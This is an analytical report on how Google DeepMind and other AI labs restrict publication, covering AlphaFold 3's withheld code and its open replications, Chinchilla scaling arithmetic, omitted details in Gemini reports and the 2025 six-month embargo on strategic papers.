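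The November 2024 terms also fit the commercial explanation better. They exclude a company that designs vaccines but admit any academic Google approves, and their ban on training similar models does more to protect Google from competitors than to protect the public from poison. Checking applicants and marking each copy could serve both commercial and biosecurity purposes, so biosecurity may have influenced how Google handles the weights. But it does not explain why Dunbrack could not see the code during a confidential review, where the risk of misuse would have been very small.

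### How close the independent versions came

Several groups built their own versions from the published description. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* compares AlphaFold 3 with two of them, Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Chai-1 from the start-up Chai Discovery. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better overall, probably because it had extra training data for DNA and RNA. For pairs of proteins and for proteins with small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error.

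The same paper reports how often each model's best prediction passed a set of checks for physical faults. AlphaFold 3 passed in about 58 per cent of cases, Boltz-1 in 43 per cent and Chai-1 in 27 per cent. The MIT group then made a modified version of Boltz-1, Boltz-1x, which passed in 97 per cent, so outsiders had improved on AlphaFold 3 in a weakness its developers had admitted.

Other models had more trouble matching AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. On FoldBench, a public set of test structures, AlphaFold 3 predicted an acceptable fit between antibody and target in 47.9 per cent of cases, well ahead of the other models, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, which allowed each program 100 predictions per complex, AlphaFold 3 also generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and on T-cell receptors, which immune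 cells use to recognise infected cells. The gap matters commercially because antibodies are a large class of drugs, and the companies that develop them are not allowed to use AlphaFold 3's weights.

Papers disagree on whether the next version, Boltz-2, is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3, whereas *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says it does notably better on recent structures, especially those with antibodies. Such comparisons depend on the test cases and on when each model's training data ends. AlphaFold 3 was trained on structures released up to September 2021, so a newer model may do better partly because it was trained on more examples.

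ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to remove that advantage. It released an open version called Protenix in January 2025, then Protenix-v1, which has 368 million parameters, in February 2026. The company reported that Protenix-v1 was the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests with the same training data cut-off date, model size and amount of computing per prediction. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) adds that companies may use Protenix freely.

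AlQuraishi's group started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode in 2024, and its version, OpenFold3, came out on 28 October 2025. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs the project's executive committee, says an exact copy is difficult because some technical settings and small adjustments appear neither in DeepMind's code nor in the supplement to its paper. These details can matter a great deal in a large model. Haibe-Kains had made almost the same complaint about the mammogram system.

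The first release of OpenFold3 was the only open model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, but OpenFold still listed matching it on every kind of molecule as a future goal. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium reported competitive results on most kinds. It also published the training data and training code, which Google DeepMind had not included in its package, so other groups can now retrain such a model from scratch.

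Five drug companies are using that freedom to train OpenFold3 on their own data. Only about 2 per cent of the public structures contain a molecule that resembles a drug, while the companies hold thousands more in private. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own 4,000 to 8,000 structures, and Apheris, a Berlin company, combines the copies into one model without seeing the structures. AlphaFold 3's terms would forbid this project because they don't allow companies to use the model or obtain its weights.

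The letter's warning about months of wasted effort was therefore right, but the restrictions did not keep the technology from others for long. Protenix appeared eight months after the *Nature* paper. By 2026, companies could use an open model that did most of what AlphaFold 3 did.

### AlphaGenome and IsoDDE

Google used similar terms for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how stretches of DNA control gene activity. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* (2025) make the weights and predictions free for certain non-commercial uses, and again let Google decide at its sole discretion which organisations receive the weights. Google has thus kept the compromise it reached after the AlphaFold 3 protest. It is less open than the release of AlphaFold 2, but it gives academics far more access than a server with a daily limit.

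Isomorphic Labs shared much less about its own successor to AlphaFold 3. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug-discovery system, in a 27-page technical report. The company reported that IsoDDE predicted how strongly a drug binds to a protein better than Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods did. AlQuraishi told Scientific American, in *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, that the advance was on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but that "we know nothing of the details". Jaderberg, by then Isomorphic's president, said the company had no plans to reveal them.

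Other scientists could only guess how Isomorphic had done it. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals suspected that private data from drug companies had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, thought that better use of public data could explain most of the improvement. Pseudocode like AlphaFold 3's would have shown how Isomorphic's model differed from theirs, though it would not have settled their disagreement completely.

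### Is a paper without code better than none?

Another Retraction Watch reader preferred that companies publish their advances with restrictions rather than keep them secret, and hoped that *Nature*'s decision would encourage drug companies to share some of what they know. IsoDDE provides some evidence for this view. Isomorphic published it as a company report, the form that the letter had called suitable for AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure, and outsiders learned much less from it than from the AlphaFold 3 paper, which gave them enough information to build Boltz, Chai, Protenix and OpenFold3. Those programs have helped newer ones. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), which describes an open drug-discovery system, thanks the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams for releasing their code.

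A detailed paper without code is better than no paper, but *Nature* had other choices. Johnson suggested that Google DeepMind could have posted the manuscript as a preprint, then published it in a journal when it was ready to release the code. Biologists would have had the pseudocode and the server just as early. Google would have gone without *Nature*'s approval for six months, which would have given it a reason to finish the release sooner.

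Google might have refused and never sent the paper back, leaving readers with only the preprint. That seems unlikely to have harmed science much, since the groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 needed the description of the method, not its publication in *Nature*. *Nature* could also have published the paper in May on condition that Google commit to a release date. Instead, scientists had to rely on a promise on X, which, as Johnson pointed out, was not a binding agreement with the journal.

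## The 2023 decision to share less after ChatGPT

Google DeepMind withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 but published a detailed description of the method. More than a year earlier, Google had decided to hold back some papers altogether. Jeff Dean told the company's researchers in February 2023 that a competitor was learning too much from their work. Demis Hassabis, who still ran DeepMind as a separate laboratory, had also talked about sharing less, but he was worried about both competitors and dangerous uses of AI. The two concerns overlap but call for different rules about which papers to hold back and for how long.

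### Dean's announcement

Three months after ChatGPT came out, Dean told a quarterly meeting of Google's research division that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the research into products, according to the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). He said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Dean had encouraged publication for so long that the newspaper likened his department to a university.

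Two people who knew about the meeting gave the Post this account on condition of anonymity. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* repeated the account but relied on the Post, so the article is not independent confirmation. The Post also interviewed 11 current and former employees, most of them anonymously, about Google's wider change of direction.

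Taken literally, the rule would have prevented the publication of nearly all theoretical work, which seldom becomes a product. The Post does not list exempt subjects, but it describes the change as additional approval for "relevant" AI research, which suggests a stricter check on work close to chatbots. Google's output that year supports this narrower reading. *2023: A year of groundbreaking advances in AI and computing* (Dean, Hassabis and Manyika, 2023) lists new research on weather forecasting, algorithms and quantum error correction, which was years away from any product. Google also released TPUGraphs, a data set of 44 million graphs, to encourage open research on making machine learning more efficient. Dean was addressing Google Research, not DeepMind, so DeepMind's papers from early 2023 do not show how strictly Google applied the rule.

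Some researchers first heard of the restrictions at the meeting. Those working on large language models had already noticed a change in December 2022, when executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. One former researcher told the Post that a paper could need repeated, intense reviews with senior staff.

Employees watching the live stream responded with cheerful emoji. "OpenAI was beating us at our own game," one of them told the newspaper, and others hoped the change would help Google regain its lead. But some feared a rival would publish the same discovery and take the credit while their own paper waited for approval.

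Others worried, with reason, that managers could use the extra approval to suppress papers like *Stochastic Parrots*, the 2020 critique of large language models. In 2020 the managers at least had to find fault with the paper. Under the new rule they could have held it until it became a product, which would never happen with a critique of language models.

Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told the Post that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company had carried out hundreds of reviews of AI products since setting up a review process in 2018. He did not confirm or deny the rule or explain why papers had to wait, though his comments may have reassured people who thought Google was launching chatbots too hastily.

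Weeks before the meeting, Dean signed a statement on AI with Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The Decoder's *Google's top management takes position on AI progress* reports that two of the statement's five chapters were about responsible AI and stressed the need for developers to work together. Withholding papers gives other developers less to work with, though it does not rule out cooperation on safety.

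### Hassabis on "freeloaders"

In TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (12 January 2023), Hassabis said that AI companies would have to start thinking about "the freeloaders", people who read others' research but contribute none of their own. He included nation states among them but declined to name any. TIME took him to be suggesting that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly.

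The interviewer later wrote that the interview took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out (Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). So Hassabis, unlike Dean, was probably not reacting to OpenAI's success. He also urged competitors in the interview to be more careful, and compared some people in the field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

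His complaint about freeloaders combines a commercial worry with a security worry. A company that reads Google's papers and publishes nothing gains a commercial advantage, even if it only builds a better search engine. A hostile government might use the same papers for surveillance or weapons, and Google would have reason to worry about that even if it sold no products.

Dean's rule addresses the commercial worry, because once Google has launched a product, it has had its head start and can publish. But launching a product doesn't make the research behind it less dangerous, so a rule meant to prevent harm would have to depend on what a paper contains. Under such a rule, Google might publish a harmless discovery at once and keep a dangerous one secret for years, whether or not it had a use for either.

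Google was also speeding up its own launches. The Post reports that the company had lowered the bar for releasing experimental AI tools to small groups. If danger had been the main reason for withholding papers, one would expect Google to have slowed its products too, though it could argue that it was more careful than its rivals and therefore safer to trust with powerful systems. Brian Lee, the former Google Brain researcher whose essay explained why Google had once published so freely, described the commercial logic: in "wartime", he wrote, "it also matters how much your competitors' slice of the pie is growing".

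### What Chinchilla told DeepMind's rivals

A DeepMind paper from March 2022 shows how much a competitor could learn from published research. A company about to train a language model usually knows how many chips it can use and for how long. With those chips, it can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, or weights, and the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

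In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make their models larger. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other laboratories then built larger and larger models but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

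In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this advice by training more than 400 models. They found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a tenfold increase in computing power should go with about 3.2 times as much of each. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every model, so its figures for short runs came from models that were still partway through the schedule. Those models would have done better with a schedule that matched the length of the run.

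The calculation that follows from this finding is short. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives about 5.0 × 10^23 operations. DeepMind's more exact figure was 5.76 × 10^23.

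*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher used about one. Replacing D with 20N gives C ≈ 120 × N². For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23, N² is 4.8 × 10^21, so the model should have about 69 billion parameters and be trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

DeepMind built almost exactly that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing budget as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it much cheaper to run, and a company with millions of users pays that running cost for every question they ask.

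A competitor could use the paper's ratio of tokens to parameters to plan its next model, without DeepMind's code or weights and without paying for 400 experiments of its own. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

Google also used the Chinchilla finding. Dean and colleagues list "compute-optimal scaling" as one ingredient of PaLM 2, the language model that Google put into its Bard chatbot and other products in May 2023. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google used Hoffmann's method to choose the number of training tokens for the largest versions of PaLM 2's successor. If Dean's rule had applied to the Chinchilla paper, its publication might have been delayed by about 14 months, until PaLM 2 was released.

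### The safety case for secrecy

Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla research would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies might use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. He said DeepMind published it partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, wished DeepMind had decided otherwise. He said so in an Effective Altruism Forum post that mainly praised the laboratory for avoiding publicity. He thought DeepMind had led the excitement about human-level AI from about 2013 to 2016 and had then deliberately stepped back, promoting AlphaStar, its program for the computer game StarCraft, much less than it could have. He suspected that it was also keeping some research to itself, and thought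 this restraint probably put it at a disadvantage. Soares considered the restraint a public service because he thought publicity draws more money and attention into an arms race that he expects to kill everyone.

Someone can reject that forecast and still favor secrecy if they think that advanced AI carries some risk of disaster and that researchers need more time to learn how to control it. A paper like Chinchilla lets every developer, including the most careless, train a better model for the same money, and nobody can take it back once it is published. Withholding it makes the public wait somewhat longer for better chatbots but gives safety researchers some of the time they need. Each month of delay is useful, even if other laboratories eventually make the same discovery.

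Hassabis's reason for publishing only partly answers this. Secrecy would not have slowed down any competitors that already knew about the finding. But the paper would still have helped all the companies that did not know, and the board's worry about less scrupulous firms applied to them too.

It is unclear how much secrecy slows AI progress. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that staff at leading laboratories said it has little effect, and that companies might as well publish, because people change employers so often. Hassabis disagreed but did not estimate the size of the effect. If he is right, secrecy slows the field, which Soares would welcome. Most other researchers would probably consider this a loss, because it would also delay medical and climate research.

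Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. DeepMind found the flaw in Kaplan's advice because Kaplan's group had published its method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of the data from Hoffmann's paper and re-examined its estimates. For Soares, an error that makes AI development less efficient may be a good thing. But outsiders also find errors in safety claims by examining methods and data, and they have less to examine when a company withholds these for fear of helping rivals.

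### The figures missing from the reports

OpenAI was also withholding more. In March 2023, a month after Dean's announcement and two months before the public learned of it, the company published *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It refused to disclose the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". One chart in the report shows how closely OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but it gives computing power only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much the model used.

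Large developers had disclosed more about their models a year earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues could list the size and number of training tokens of five large models from several companies, including Google's LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 168 billion tokens. The table compares what their paper disclosed about Chinchilla with what Google later disclosed about its main models in the first Gemini report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

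| | Chinchilla, 2022 | Gemini 1.0, 2023 | Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion parameters | Only for the two smallest models: 1.8 and 3.25 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Amount of training data | 1.4 trillion tokens | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Kinds of training data | Text | Web pages, books, code, images, audio, video | Web pages, code, images, audio, video | Web pages and other text, code, images, audio, video; also licensed, user and AI-generated data |
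| Computing power | 5.76 × 10^23 operations | Types of chip, but no total | Type of chip and size of each cluster, but no total | "TPUs" |
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer, with some details | Mixture-of-experts transformer | Mixture-of-experts transformer |

The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Hoffmann's paper was about how large a model should be and could hardly leave out the size, while the Gemini documents describe commercial products. But Google also published LaMDA's figures, although LaMDA was not a study of model size.

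Google still publishes precise but incomplete details about the computing power it uses. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several clusters of 8,960 chips each, and the system spent 93.4 per cent of the run doing calculations. Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of the training steps because it suspected faulty hardware, and confirmed a fault in 6 per cent of those cases. Other companies running thousands of chips might learn something from these figures. But Google left out the number of clusters and the length of the run, so readers can't work out the total computing power used. For Gemini 1.0, a total would also have allowed a rough estimate of the largest model's size, because Google had used the Chinchilla method to choose the number of training tokens.

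Google also leaves out some details of architecture. It says that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model by using only some of its parameters for each token. But it does not say how many parameters these models have in total or how many they use for each token.

Google has become more open about where its data comes from. The Gemini 3 Pro card mentions commercial licences, material from users of Google's products and text written by AI, none of which appears in the first report's description of its pre-training data. But "books", which were on the 2023 list, are not named on either later list. This may just be a change of wording, since books could come under "text" in the newest list.

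### Less for outsiders to check

Researchers have had to guess at what companies leave out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes OpenAI's report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand how GPT-4 is built. The paper used published scaling laws to calculate that a model of one possible size would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, some 60 times as many as were available for GPT-3. It therefore speculated that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model instead. Research like Chinchilla is useful to competitors, but it also gives outsiders a way to test claims about closed models.

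Missing information about training data does more harm, because the data affects the scores that companies advertise. Google looked for test questions in Gemini's training data and decided not to report results on one test, LAMBADA, after finding problems. It also trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred additional steps on web pages related to HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The model then scored 96.0 per cent, compared with the 92.3 per cent that Google measured for GPT-4. Google warned that such scores depend heavily on what is in the training data, and left this one out of its main comparison. Google was honest about these problems, but only it had the data to run the checks, so readers have to trust that it examined the scores it did publish just as carefully.

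Some Google employees saw this difficulty at the time and told the Post that outside experts should be able to examine the company's models and that Google should document the training data. They suggested this as an alternative to internal safety scores, which some of them considered largely for show.

### Telling danger from competition

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence but didn't specify which details each applied to. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emphasised safety in an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fox Business, saying OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely because AI would eventually become so powerful that "it just does not make sense to open-source". He may well have believed this, but the view also suited a company that had just overtaken Google. Fox Business suggests that both companies also had a legal motive, since training data often includes copyrighted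 material and disclosing it could invite lawsuits.

Some of the omissions are easier to defend on safety grounds than others. A detailed training method could help someone build a dangerous system, but a finished model's parameter count is almost useless to a criminal, though it helps competitors estimate what the model cost and how to match it. Soares might reply that helping competitors catch up is dangerous because it speeds up the race. That argument is consistent, but it would justify keeping almost any commercial secret, and Google would also have to apply it to its own launches.

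Google does give sizes for Gemma, its family of models with downloadable weights. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists sizes between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters. Hiding these numbers would be pointless, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The Gemma models are smaller than Google's best, but Google has the least control over their misuse. If revealing a model's size were dangerous, Google would have more reason to worry about it with Gemma than with Gemini, which stays on Google's own servers.

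A company could protect itself from competitors and still allow a check on its safety claims by giving the unpublished details to outside experts in confidence. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to do this, and that the experts would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, has sections on independent testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks. Independent testers can find out what a model can do without knowing its size, but they need its training data to rule out that it had already seen the test questions.

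## The embargo on strategic papers

Jeff Dean's rule of February 2023 held back papers until Google had turned the research into a product. On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported a more formal arrangement at the merged laboratory. It said Google DeepMind had made its publication review stricter and was imposing a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Several other news sites repeated the story, but they all relied on the Financial Times and so add no independent evidence. Google DeepMind provided some itself when it said it was updating its policies and defended the changes.

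### What an author faced

Press accounts describe strategic papers as those that concern generative AI and could help competitors. Google has not published its criteria or said who applies them. The embargo would presumably cover a paper on a better way to train chatbots but not one on weather forecasting. Many papers are harder to classify. A faster way to run neural networks, for instance, could improve both a weather forecast and a rival's chatbot.

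The author also had to persuade several people that the paper was worth publishing. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com article, describes this as a requirement for multiple approvals. Such a requirement can stop many papers even if each reviewer approves most of them. If four people must agree and each independently approves nine papers in ten, about two-thirds get through. Real reviewers follow the same policy and will often object to the same papers, so fewer papers would be stopped than this calculation suggests.

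Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describes a six-month embargo on everything the company considers strategic, whereas ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that papers sometimes had to wait up to six months. It is not public when the six months begin or whether researchers may submit a paper to a conference in the meantime.

An embargo can delay a paper much longer if it forbids submission as well as publication. Suppose a team finishes a paper in April, a month before the deadline for a conference that announces its decisions in September. A six-month embargo that starts in April ends in October. If it allows submission, the team loses little except the chance to post an early preprint. If it forbids submission, the team misses the deadline. It can post a preprint in October, but it must wait for another conference, and the reviewed paper may appear more than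 a year after the work was done.

DeepMind had withheld results for months at a time before the embargo. It kept AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui secret for almost sixteen weeks, and biologists waited about eight months for the AlphaFold 2 paper. A six-month embargo is therefore not unusually long for research that goes to a journal. It is a much bigger change for language model researchers, who are used to posting a preprint as soon as it is ready.

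The company could also refuse to publish a paper at all, according to ITdaily. A refusal is worse for the author than an embargo, because an embargo has an end date. The number of papers that Google DeepMind has delayed or refused is not public.

Some of these details are better sourced than others. The Financial Times attributed its account of stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy to all seven researchers. Three former researchers said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or expose weaknesses in Gemini. The most widely repeated remarks each came from one person. A current researcher said they could not "imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", and a former one said the company had come to care more about products than about research for the public good. Journalists presented the embargo and multiple approvals as company policy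 without saying how many of the seven described them.

### Three kinds of withheld paper

The researchers said Google DeepMind was unwilling to publish papers that contained ideas rivals could use, made Gemini look bad, or exposed weaknesses in a rival's model.

The embargo seems designed for papers with useful ideas. Withholding one delays outsiders' access to a method but does not mislead them. Six months is too short by the standard Nate Soares sets in *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, the forum post that praised DeepMind for avoiding publicity. He advises against working on more capable AI at all, and recommends that anyone who does so anyway choose an employer that can keep the research private.

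His argument does not apply to papers that make Gemini look bad. joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the Financial Times report, mentions one that Google DeepMind allegedly blocked because it compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a comparison could hardly help a competitor build a better model. The objection to blocking it is that customers and other researchers get a false picture of Gemini.

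Suppose Google's researchers compare Gemini with a rival model on ten kinds of task, and each model wins five. If Google publishes only Gemini's five wins, every paper may be accurate, but readers will think Gemini is better at everything. Outsiders can limit the damage by running their own comparisons once a model is on sale, but unlike Google's staff, they cannot test it before release or look inside it. Google had already caused this kind of distortion in 2020, when a manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" about recommendation systems.

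Google DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* likewise reports that the laboratory held back work on OpenAI's weaknesses as well as its own. Competition alone doesn't explain this decision, since the paper would have embarrassed Google's main rival. The reported reason was a fear of seeming "hostile". Perhaps managers expected OpenAI to respond by publishing Gemini's faults. If both companies withhold what they know about each other for this reason, the public learns less about the safety of both products. Other developers may also be unaware that their own models have the same flaws.

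A delay also harms papers about a model's weaknesses more than papers about new methods. A good training method is still useful after six months, but by then a comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 may describe two models that few people use. However, the most detailed account mentions only one blocked paper about Gemini and one about ChatGPT. Even if the sources are right, two cases do not establish that the company had a general rule against these subjects.

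### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and still released hundreds of papers a year. It argued that the changes saved researchers wasted effort by making clear early on what they could publish. It said it followed responsible disclosure for security flaws, which means giving the affected company time to fix a flaw before making it public. According to Nolan, it also said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

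Hundreds of papers is a lot for an AI company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 64 generative-AI papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for shared authorship, or about 12 a year each. Google DeepMind's figure covers every subject it works on, including proteins and nuclear fusion, so the numbers are not directly comparable. A laboratory that publishes hundreds of papers a year could also still be withholding the few that its competitors most want to read.

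Early notice prevents researchers from spending a year on a paper that is then refused. It also influences what they study. If researchers know that the company will not release an unfavourable comparison with GPT-4, most will choose another subject, and there will be no refused paper to complain about. Google's "sensitive topics" review of 2020 could have had the same effect, because researchers had to consult lawyers and public relations staff before they started work.

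Responsible disclosure is standard practice in computer security, and it would be a good reason to delay the ChatGPT paper while OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities. But researchers would normally publish afterwards, and looking hostile would not be a reason to stop them. The company's reply therefore justifies a delay, but the report described a refusal to publish. Google could clear this up by saying whether it told OpenAI about the vulnerabilities and whether the paper was ever published.

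Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that develops AI for scientific research, expected much wider damage. She told The Next Web it was hard to imagine projects as important as AlphaFold "being released so readily under this new diktat". AlphaFold is a doubtful example, because the reported embargo covers generative AI, and Google had already restricted AlphaFold 3 a year earlier for the sake of its drug-discovery business. Her prediction that researchers elsewhere will have less access to DeepMind's work is more plausible, though her company also stands to gain from research that others share freely.

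### Evidence from outside the report

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, confirmed part of the story under his own name four weeks before the newspaper published it. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic and wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined Google Brain in 2018. He said he had been able to publish only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the laboratory's leaders and praised his immediate managers. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default and scientific papers should not contain publicity or legal hedging.

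Carlini's account is good evidence that the review had become stricter, since he describes his own experience and could not have been influenced by the newspaper's report. It also weakens the company's argument based on the number of papers. He points out that outsiders might have thought he was publishing without trouble, because they saw the papers but not the effort it took to get them approved. However, he chose not to publish the details of his complaints, and he does not mention a six-month embargo. As a security researcher, he is a better witness to how Google DeepMind treats papers about flaws than to how it treats commercially valuable ideas.

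If the company delays papers by six months, some of them should contain signs of it. Google DeepMind's publications list dates *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* to 23 December 2024 and *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* to 17 January 2025. Both are about improving reasoning in language models, which would interest any competitor, so the laboratory had not stopped publishing such work altogether. But the list gives only the date a paper became public, so one dated 17 January could have been ready that week or the previous July.

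A paper's contents sometimes show when the work took place. The AlphaFold 2 paper, for example, mentions a copy of a database that the team downloaded five months before publication. A paper that tests only year-old language models probably describes work done well before publication. The company may have caused the delay, but the authors may also have been slow, or a journal may have asked for more experiments. Proving an embargo would require a dated internal draft or an author's statement that the company imposed the delay, and neither is public for any particular paper.

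The laboratory continued to publish research that it had less commercial reason to hide. On 2 April 2025, the day after the report, it released a paper on preparing for AI that outperforms people (Axios, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025).

There is no public evidence of a change in 2026 either. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory in August, and when Nolan described the publication rules later that month, she still relied on the 2025 report and mentioned no revision. Google has promised that the laboratory will keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, but that does not necessarily include the freedom to publish, since researchers can choose their own projects while the company decides which results to release.

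### What six months is worth

Suppose a rival would have found the same idea *t* months after Google was ready to publish, even without reading the paper. The head start that Google gains from the embargo, in months, is then

head start = min(6, t)

or whichever of the two numbers is smaller. If OpenAI is already testing the idea and needs only two more months, Google gains two months. If nobody else would have thought of it for two years, Google gains six months and gives up the other eighteen by publishing. Researchers who change employers can make *t* shorter.

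By the same calculation, the embargo hurts researchers most when it helps Google least. If a rival publishes the idea two months into the embargo, Google has gained very little, but its researchers have lost the credit for being first. If nobody else is close, the researchers lose only time.

Six months is a long time in the competition between leading models. Google launched Gemini 2.5 in late March 2025 and Gemini 3 about eight months later, and Gemini 3 outperformed every rival. By August 2026, roughly nine months after that, Google's strongest released model ranked sixth or seventh on an index of overall performance, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis compiles the index, gave Nolan this ranking.

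A six-month delay is therefore about three-quarters as long as the time between those two versions of Gemini, and two-thirds as long as the time it took Google to lose its lead. A competitor that reads about a better training method in January might use it in a model it starts training in March. If the paper comes out in July, the competitor may have to wait until its next model to use the method.

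This is probably close to the greatest benefit a delay can bring, because one method rarely decides which company leads. Google's engineers blamed its decline in 2026 on its neglect of coding, which secrecy about papers could not have prevented. After the Financial Times reported the embargo, Google rose to first place and then fell behind again, so its ranking is little help in judging whether the policy works.

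A six-month delay matters much less for a fundamental idea. Google published the transformer in 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so holding the paper back for six months would still have left OpenAI almost five years to use it. The researcher who could not imagine Google publishing that paper today was presumably thinking of a refusal to publish it at all. An embargo makes more sense for practical improvements that a rival could put into its next model and that will be widely known or out of date within a year or so.

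A six-month embargo is also milder than Dean's 2023 rule, at least for papers the company eventually approves. Dean's rule might have delayed the Chinchilla paper by about 14 months. A six-month embargo would have moved it from March to September 2022, still before ChatGPT came out.

### Rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic is more secretive than Google about research that makes models more capable. It generally does not publish such work, under the approach it set out in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), but it does publish safety research. A paper on a better training method could therefore stay private at Anthropic long after Google's embargo would have ended. Carlini understood the policy in much the same way after more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, who told him that safety should not be a competitive advantage, so they publish what they learn about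 it. He acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

Anthropic's rule also depends on how the company classifies a paper. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research. The method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers, so another company could reasonably call the same work strategic.

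OpenAI reviews its employees' papers too. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he had helped draft several versions of its publication policies and considered some limits reasonable in a company. By the time he left in October 2024, he found the limits too restrictive. He also found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about because so many people examined what OpenAI released, a reason that would apply equally at Google.

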